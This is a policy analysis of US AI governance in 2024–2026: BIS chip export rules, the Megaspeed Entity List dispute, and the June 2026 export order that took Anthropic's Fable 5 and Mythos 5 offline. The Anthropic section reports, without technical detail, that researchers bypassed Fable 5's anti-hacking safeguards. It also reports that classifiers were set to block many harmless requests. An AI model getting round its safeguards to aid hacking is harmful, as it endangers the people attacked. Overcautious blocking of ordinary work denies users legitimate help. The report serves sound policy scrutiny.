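Commerce assigned BIS, which already surveyed defense suppliers, to collect the reports that Biden's 2023 executive order required from frontier developers. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required developers to report quarterly on whether they had trained a model above the order's computing threshold or planned to do so within six months. The rule would also have covered owners of clusters that exceeded the order's hardware threshold and had machines linked at more than 300 gigabits per second. BIS would then have sent questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. BIS expected the rule to affect no more than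 15 companies.

BIS had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order. The rule would have given the government advance notice of training runs, though it would not have let BIS stop them. Without it, the center could learn about upcoming runs only from companies that chose to disclose them.

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a much bigger rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It created worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and, for the first time, controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*). The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of it. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving countries that accepted its security terms access to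 the best models and large clusters of chips.

It divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could import chips almost freely, and countries under arms embargoes, including China, could expect denial. Most other countries had a national limit of 790 million TPP through 2027. Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training frontier models, has a TPP of about 15,824, so the limit was equal to

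790,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 50,000 chips.

Approved data center operators could build beyond that limit if they met security requirements.

The control on weights used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. BIS would have required a license to send the weights of such a model to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and the allied group. It exempted open-weight models, since anyone can already download them. The control was directed at theft and at copies stored abroad, so a foreign customer could still have used the model over the internet. But it treated a trained model as a controlled product, which gave BIS a reason to know which models were dangerous, and no other part of the government was better placed than the center to tell it.

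On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. Chip companies had protested, as had friendly governments placed in the middle group. Their objections had merit, because the rule limited imports even by Poland, a NATO member, and a buyer in such a country might well have turned to Chinese suppliers once those suppliers had chips to sell.

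The replacement took 18 months, during which the old rule stayed on the books but was not enforced, and exporters were unsure how much of it still applied. On May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that Chinese companies' foreign operations still needed licenses, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule. Quartz (2026) reported that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had been able to get advanced chips through countries such as Malaysia. A bureau spokesperson said the requirement had not changed since 2023, but it had probably not been working well if the bureau had to restate it.

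### Commerce as a salesman and shareholder

The Trump administration wants other countries to depend on American AI. In July 2025 Trump ordered Commerce to create the American AI Exports Program. When BIS considers whether a sale by one of the program's 33 groups is too risky, Commerce, its parent department, has already endorsed that group and promised it a faster review.

The administration applied similar reasoning to China. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it could no longer use. In July the administration changed its mind. Lutnick argued that Chinese developers should get used to American technology, as long as they did not get the best American technology. This is a serious argument, because a developer who writes software for Nvidia's chips has a reason to keep buying them instead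 of helping a Chinese rival improve. But the same chips help Chinese companies build and run better models now.

In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. He had asked for 20 percent. The legal basis was weak, because the 2018 act forbids charging a fee for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A company that needs a license is in a poor position to refuse such a payment, which weakens the defense that Nvidia and AMD agreed to it. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not yet issued a regulation implementing the arrangement.

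In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the US government received 25 percent of the sales. Measured by TPP, the H200 is almost seven times as powerful as the H20. A BIS rule that took effect on January 15, 2026, moved applications to export such chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, exporters had to certify that there was enough supply for American customers, have a third party test the chips in the United States, and check who would use them, including remotely. The testing requirement also helped the government collect its share, because chips from Taiwan had to enter the country before going on to China, and Trump put a 25 percent tariff on them when they arrived. A tax on imports avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes, though the result for Nvidia is much the same.

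The conditions may make these sales somewhat safer, but the government now loses money whenever BIS refuses a license, which was not true when BIS wrote the 2022 rules.

Commerce also became a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the American chipmaker Intel, about 9.9 percent of the company, at $20.47 each:

433.3 million × $20.47 ≈ $8.9 billion.

The government bought its Intel shares with grant money it had awarded to the company but not yet paid. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it cannot easily run the company. But the Commerce Department still benefits if Intel's shares rise, while BIS, its export control bureau, decides where Intel and its competitors may sell.

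### Megaspeed

In November 2026 the conflict became a public cabinet fight over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud computing company. The news site The Information reported that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary sent at least $7.5 billion in Nvidia chips to China over two years (cited in Rogelberg 2026, *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*). The Justice Department is investigating whether this broke export controls.

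According to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), officials opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, but BIS did not add the company to the Entity List until 17 months later.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay. In an interview quoted in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026), he said the Treasury, the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the State Department and the US trade representative had wanted to list Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen". The Entity List committee decides by majority vote, and its members are Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other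 Companies to Entity List* (2026). By Bessent's account, three of those five wanted the listing. But Commerce chairs the committee, and BIS writes and publishes the rule that adds a company. A majority can evidently do little if Commerce does not bring the case to a vote or does not publish the result.

Bessent was defending the Treasury during a scandal and had an interest in blaming someone else. Commerce may also have wanted stronger evidence first. Bot Mutiny notes that even when BIS listed Megaspeed and six other companies in a rule filed on November 23, it cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. But the law requires only a significant risk, and Nvidia had acted in June 2025 even though it was giving up a large customer.

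Other reports also describe the department resisting controls. According to Rogelberg, *The New York Times* reported that administration officials asked the cloud company Oracle to cancel a $7 billion deal to lease chips to Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Jeffrey Kessler, whom the Senate had confirmed in 2025 to run BIS, told them that Lutnick had concerns because canceling would stop a shipment of 100,000 Nvidia chips. Lutnick reportedly argued that new restrictions would inflame the trade war with China. In June 2026 he had also decided against adding more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, to the Entity List. The center's critical reports on DeepSeek evidently did not settle that question, though they covered the quality and security of its models, while the Entity List is about a company's conduct.

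Congress had begun to ask questions before the scandal. In July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand information on the enforcement of chip controls (Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026)). In November, Maria Cantwell, her counterpart on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Lutnick that the United States could not keep its lead in AI if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls" (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026)). Some Republicans were angry too. Lutnick will testify voluntarily to the Banking Committee on December 17, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026).

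### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new chip rule took effect during this fight. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent them from a data center abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a license when an exporter knows its chips will go to a data center that supplies a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. The rule covers data centers anywhere in the world.

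"A lot" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, that is

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

At full speed, 758 H100s working on 16-bit numbers would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ operations that the Biden rules used to define a very large training run. BIS therefore set the limit low enough to catch far more than frontier model training. The Oracle deal, with 100,000 chips, would have been more than 130 times the limit if each chip was at least as powerful as an H100.

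BIS also counts linked data centers together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing a Chinese customer's work among them. An operator that bought its chips for other customers needs a license if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the limit. Existing suppliers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face possible restrictions on future exports. BIS will review applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business. The rule exempts commercial systems that recommend products or posts, such as those of online shops and social media companies.

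Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files reports. This exemption favors American cloud companies over local ones, which makes the control a minor form of export promotion as well.

The rule's weakest part is probably the word "knows". A data center may have hundreds of customers, some of them shell companies, and BIS has to rely on exporters and operators to find out who owns them, though the rule does require exporters and operators to investigate. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier data center deals "contestable", which suggests that companies may fight over past deals as well as future ones.

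BIS formally withdrew the diffusion rule at the same time, including code 4E091 for model weights. The export control list no longer has an entry for trained models, although BIS can still restrict an individual company's models by letter.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. Agencies often negotiate over a rule, but they rarely announce that another department wrote it. Lutnick's department may have been disowning a rule it disliked. Either way, the White House had taken the most important chip rule in years away from the bureau responsible for writing it, without any change in the law.

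### Two agencies that the government divided

The usual remedy for such a conflict is to assign promotion and regulation to separate agencies. In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both promoting nuclear power and ensuring its safety. By the early 1970s critics thought that the AEC's promotional role was undermining its work on safety. Its leaders had played down doubts about emergency cooling systems, but some of its own experts testified to those doubts at hearings in 1972. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 gave safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

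In March 1979 the NRC showed it was willing to act by ordering five reactors to shut down because of errors in calculating how their pipes would withstand an earthquake. But after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down two weeks later, a presidential commission found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Much of its staff had come from the AEC, and the split had removed the duty to promote the industry without immediately changing how they thought.

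The Minerals Management Service, part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected many billions of dollars a year in royalties and fees, and enforced safety rules on the companies' rigs. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people and started the largest offshore oil spill in American history. A month later Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the agency split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. A presidential commission concluded in 2011 that the pursuit of revenue had come to dominate the agency at the expense of safety.

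This second case resembles Commerce in one respect, because the government now earns money from the chip sales that BIS has to approve. But it gives only limited support for breaking up Commerce, because Salazar left all three bodies inside Interior. Commerce already has a similar structure, with BIS, the trade promoters and NIST in separate bureaus under one secretary. The Megaspeed case suggests that separate bureaus are not enough when the secretary takes a side. The main precedent for a stronger separation is the AEC.

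### The case for one department

Defenders of the present arrangement can reply that someone has to weigh security against sales, and that a department with both jobs will understand both. Officials who only police exports are blamed when chips reach the Chinese army but get no credit for the sales they allow, so they have a reason to refuse too many. The NRC's record partly supports this argument. Its critics have long complained that it approves new reactors too slowly, and in 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power.

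The other argument is about expertise. The Federation of American Scientists says nearly two-fifths of the AI Action Plan's recommendations involve Commerce, and argues that export promotion, export control and standards all depend on a deep understanding of AI models and hardware. It wants a single national laboratory to serve all three, whose work would include identifying which models or chips might justify export controls. The government has few such experts, and if three agencies competed to hire them, each could easily end up with a weak team.

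The argument from expertise is good, but it does not require a single secretary. The center already works with the NSA and the national laboratories, which belong to other departments, and could advise an independent export agency in the same way. The argument about trade-offs is harder to answer, because separate agencies would still disagree and the president would have to decide between them. Trump personally approved the sales of H20 and H200 chips, so an independent BIS would probably not have prevented them. But it might well have listed Megaspeed sooner if Bessent is right that most of the departments involved already favored listing it and the obstacle was inside Commerce.

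As a compromise, the commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster proposed an independent safety agency within Interior, led by a director with a fixed term and chosen for technical skill. Congress did not adopt the proposal. A similar law for the center would keep its experts close to BIS and NIST. If such a law had also let the director choose what to publish, the center could have released its tests of DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025 without waiting for Commerce's leaders to decide.

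## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department has used its binding powers against a released frontier model only once. On June 12, 2026, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, the kind of private notice BIS had used to restrict Nvidia's chips four years earlier. Within hours, two of the world's most capable AI models were offline for everyone, and the controls lasted 18 days.

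### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

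Anthropic already had a bad relationship with the administration. In February the Defense Department had labeled it a "supply chain risk" because it would not let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found that label unconstitutional, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Shortly before the June release, officials learned that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecommunications company access to an earlier Mythos model. *Lawmakers demand answers on the administration's Anthropic restrictions* (Duncan, 2026) reports that officials considered export controls then but held off after Anthropic revoked the access. The NSA was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out, according to a *Washington Post* report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan,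 2026).

Then researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, according to Herrera and Nolan. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

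Anthropic and the administration disagree about what happened next. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on June 12 and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the newest model. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model and that Anthropic refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official called the company's response reckless. A source close to Anthropic said the company had never refused to fix anything.

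These accounts may differ less than they seem to. Anthropic told officials that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. This was a technical argument about the severity of the flaw, but officials who wanted the model taken down that afternoon could easily have heard it as a refusal.

Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic needed a license to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off all users, including Americans.

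Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter would take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). BIS has no general power to stop an American company from serving Americans. Lutnick achieved that through export law only because Anthropic could not distinguish its American users from the rest. Under a similar order, a developer that had already checked its users' identity documents could keep serving citizens and permanent residents.

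### Partial permission and withdrawal

On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the controls. Engineers sent by Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington the next day. On June 18, two House Democrats and two House Republicans sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and criteria. Rep. Liccardo's office published the questions as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026).

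On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed blocked, although it had more safeguards. Commerce could approve a list of known users for Mythos 5 one by one, which it could not do for the public. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

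He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocks ordinary programming requests more often, and a weaker Anthropic model answers those instead.

Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. Anthropic staff will work with the government's testers.
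- It will quickly report serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and will share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, but they go further than the terms NIST announced when the company signed its first agreement with the center in 2024. Computing power is especially useful to an agency with a small budget. But nothing in the list lets the government stop a release, so if it disagreed with Anthropic about the next model, it would have to rely on persuasion or another letter.

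### The two laws Lutnick cited

Lutnick relied on two provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert quoted by Reuters in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* said Commerce had never used this power before.

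The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations. It lets BIS tell a company that a particular export needs a license because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela. This provision made the document an is-informed letter.

The order applied worldwide, although the provision concerns particular countries. The ordinary rule on deemed exports takes account of a person's nationality, so a French engineer in California may need no license where a Russian one would. Lutnick's letter required a license for both. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. Commerce could reply that a Russian officer can pretend to be a French customer online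 and so evade a narrower order. That is a fair point about the public version, but it does not explain why Anthropic's own French engineers needed a license.

The House members also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, partly answered at a House hearing in July, saying that no interagency review had taken place and that an is-informed letter did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). His answer fits the regulation, which BIS has used this way for chips, but it leaves open whether the statute Lutnick also cited required more.

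### Does answering a prompt export a model?

When someone in Paris uses Fable 5, the model stays on servers that Anthropic controls. The user sends text and gets text back, but never receives the weights needed to run a copy.

Under the regulations, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026), a Lawfare article, describes three things Anthropic might be exporting.

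| What Anthropic might export | Whom a control would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees who work with them, and anyone who is sent a copy | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who receive information needed for a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks | Lutnick did not identify any such answers or items |
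| Access to the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated remote use of software as a service, not an export |

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote before the letter became public and found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. He thought model weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. Some of the model's answers arguably count too, since the regulations define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Commerce could justify a ban on all access only as a precaution, by showing that Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, a technical question that the two sides dispute. Rozenshtein wanted Congress to write a framework with standards and a defined process.

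*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review blog essay written after Bloomberg published the letter, is more skeptical. It calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain" and says it is "a considerable stretch" to treat a prompt and its reply as a release of the model. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. If using Fable 5 is not a release, Commerce had no authority to cut off foreign nationals inside the United States.

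Commerce's best counterargument is based on distillation, in which a developer asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. A foreign user could therefore extract some of the technology without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review answers with an analogy to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translation of it called object code. An expert can laboriously work backward from object code to source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a release, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with Fable 5 one either.

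The essay also considers the theory that dangerous answers are themselves exports, but notes that Lutnick restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. It finds sanctions law an even weaker alternative because Congress has barred the president from using it against "informational materials".

BIS's past positions are perhaps the strongest evidence against the order. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software, with no transfer of the underlying technology or code, is not an export. All three were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt.

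Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce regularly sends is-informed letters about chips, usually concerning particular buyers, and often follows them with public rules. It calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented. Its discussion of the legal authority is less useful now, because it appeared before the letter did and focuses on a power Lutnick did not cite, which restricts exports linked to weapons of mass destruction. But its advice that Commerce publish the nature of the threat, what Anthropic had to do about it, and whether other models might have the same weakness still applies.

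On these arguments, the order was probably lawful for people who received the weights, but its legality was doubtful for those who only sent prompts. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the order struck down, and Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

### What evidence Commerce had

Lutnick did not say in the letter what the models had done. That night, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the government had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow flaw. News reports gave other reasons for the order. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) attributed it to suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos 5.

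Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessing models was the job of the center, another part of Commerce. He did not say that the center had examined Amazon's finding before June 12.

A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. The official did not say when, and only about a day passed between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter, so it is unclear whether the government had reproduced Amazon's result before Lutnick restricted the models. It may have, since repeating a reported bypass can be quick, but measuring how much the bypass would help an attacker takes longer.

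The center's role before the release is also unclear. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and the British institute to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but its June 12 statement does not name the center. One source close to the company told Axios that the government knew about the release and did not object. Another told Reuters that the government approved it. These claims differ, because an agency that does not object may not have finished its work. If officials did approve the release after testing, they reversed themselves in three days, and it would be useful to know what their tests had missed.

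The evidence is better for the review that ended the controls. According to the US official quoted by Axios, Anthropic came to Washington hoping to show that it had already solved the problem. The center and the NSA told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. Agency heads then gradually approved the result. The national cyber director, the White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer also took part in the technical talks. When Lutnick withdrew the controls, he credited BIS's evaluation of the remaining "diversion risks".

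The center apparently helped decide when a developer could sell its product again, which it had never done under its voluntary agreements. But it published no report on the review. Only days before the order, it had reportedly been told to stop publishing its findings, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. The public account of its work comes from an anonymous official and the company it was testing.

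Those two sources are hard to reconcile. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought so of the old ones, it is hard to see why the center wanted further fixes. Perhaps the safeguards were strong in general but had a specific gap. Anthropic also had an obvious reason to report the most flattering part of the center's opinion.

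The biggest factual dispute is how much the bypass added to an attacker's abilities. Officials told Fox Business that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic says it tried the same tasks on other models, including some much weaker ones, and they could do what Fable 5 had done. If Anthropic is right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new.

The center could settle such a question by running several models on the same tasks, with and without the bypass. Commerce published no such measurement and didn't say what result the repaired model had to achieve. When the controls ended, Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was unclear what had changed officials' minds.

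### Fast action without a published standard

The order shows that Commerce can act on a frontier model within days. BIS had taken a year to close the gap that let Nvidia sell the A800 in China, but it restricted Fable 5 about a day after Jassy's call. A government cannot always wait for a complete study when a tool might help criminals attack banks or hospitals. The White House called the controls "a last resort", according to the Center for European Policy Analysis.

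The concern was also arguably reasonable by Anthropic's own standards. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, notes that Anthropic considered the version without strict safeguards too dangerous to release publicly. If people could easily bypass the safeguards on Fable 5, the public version would carry some of the same danger. The order also led Anthropic to strengthen its filters and promise the government more access.

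Commerce acted without published criteria or a hearing. An administration official did tell Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell below Mythos's level, and that anything at or above that level would have to go through the administration. This is the beginning of a criterion, but a developer could not use it to find out in advance where its own model stood.

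Ordinary licensing gives companies more protection because BIS must justify a denial. By creating a license requirement through a letter, Lutnick could take a product off the market before that duty applied. Kessler later told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary process, so companies may reasonably question how voluntary it is.

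The lack of a standard also made it harder for the government to defend itself. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was fighting Anthropic in court, celebrated the controls, and critics suspected revenge. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said the earlier fight was unrelated. That may well be true, but Commerce could have made the claim much more convincing by showing that it had applied the same test to OpenAI's and Google's models.

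Outside experts mostly thought the response was excessive. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, told Axios that it seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. Anthropic had shared the report with her, so she was not a neutral choice of reviewer, but CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* found dozens of practitioners who shared her view. The shutdown also hurt security by taking the models away from people using them to repair software.

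A workable standard cannot require perfect safeguards. Anthropic and many outside experts believe that no developer can currently make a model impossible to jailbreak, so the existence of a bypass is little help in deciding whether to withdraw a model. After the order, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it requires, and how easily others could find it. These are sensible criteria, and turning them into measurements is the sort of work NIST exists to do. It would be better for NIST to lead that work, because the companies have an interest in where the thresholds are set.

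The speed of the order is easier to defend than its duration. A government that receives an alarming report can justify a brief pause on incomplete evidence if it then tests the model, tells the company what it found, and says how to end the pause. Commerce had 18 days to publish even a short summary and did not. Amodei had argued earlier that month that the government should be able to block frontier models that pose unacceptable risks, so he and Lutnick disagreed mainly about the process.

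In July, Kessler called the order a step toward objective standards across the government and said of public rules for the industry, "I think that's going to happen" (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). Other developers had already adjusted. On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. The government had requested this limit without issuing an is-informed letter.

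## Control shifts toward the NSA and the White House, April to December 2026

Before Lutnick restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, the White House had removed one director of the center, and Trump had put other agencies in charge of a new process for testing models' hacking abilities. The center kept testing models for the rest of the year, but officials outside the Commerce Department had a growing say over who led it and what it published.

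### Two directors in one month

In April the administration picked Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead the center, but the White House removed him four days into the job. Transformer's July analysis, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, attributes the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic, which the Defense Department had labeled a supply chain risk two months earlier. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gives Burns's ties to the company as the reason. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) first reported that Burns would leave the center and then withdrew that detail, so Burns may have lost only the top job.

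The administration presumably knew where Burns had worked when it picked him. Concern about a director who used to work for one of the companies under test is reasonable, but agencies have milder remedies, such as making an official sell shares or stay out of decisions about a former employer. The center also depends on people with this kind of background, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. After April, a specialist at a frontier company who was considering a government job could see that a quarrel between the company and the White House might end that job within a week.

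Chris Fall took over in late April. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*), so he came from a department with long experience of secret research.

### The agreements of May 5

About a week later, the center announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, whose founder, Elon Musk, had led the cost-cutting drive that threatened the center in 2025. The center's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It now had arrangements with five leading American developers.

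Under the terms described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the center may evaluate models before and after release and do joint research with the developers, who often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and had published only a handful. Axios called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation ahead of guardrails. That fairly describes the White House, but the center had been doing this work all along.

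The agreements also "support testing in classified environments". This conflicts less with the center's official duties than it seems to. NIST assigns the center to lead "unclassified evaluations" of dangerous abilities, but also tells it to coordinate with the defense and intelligence agencies on evaluations, without limiting that work to unclassified ones. The May agreements let evaluators from across the government take part, so a company like xAI could sign with a civilian laboratory and NSA staff could then test its model against classified attack methods.

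President Biden's 2024 memorandum had divided the work in much the same way. The arrangement lets companies negotiate access once instead of separately with each agency. But one argument for a civilian home was that a developer could share a new model without handing it to an intelligence agency, and that is less true when the center's own agreements provide for secret testing. The center cannot publish what happens in those tests, and staff without clearances cannot read the results.

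Later that month the Commerce Department removed the section of its website about the three new agreements without explanation, according to Transformer. The agreements probably remained in effect, because two people familiar with the center's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in July.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. Its third section, which covers frontier models, gave agencies until August 1 to build a classified benchmark for hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their strongest models early.

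The order puts the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of both tasks. Defense acts through the director of the NSA, and Homeland Security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The three departments must consult other officials, including the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the secretary of commerce, who acts through the director of NIST.

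The director of the NSA alone decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order's list of people to consult on this decision includes the national cyber director, the science adviser and the director of CISA, but nobody from Commerce. The order is less clear about who decides whether a particular model has crossed the threshold. A developer may "engage the Federal Government" to find out, and the answer will presumably come from the NSA or depend on its work, because the benchmark is classified.

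| Task | Who is in charge | Role of Commerce |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified hacking benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA | Consulted, through NIST |
| Set the threshold for covered models | Director of the NSA | Not named |
| Design the voluntary framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with developers | Consulted, through NIST |
| Set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws | Treasury | Not named |

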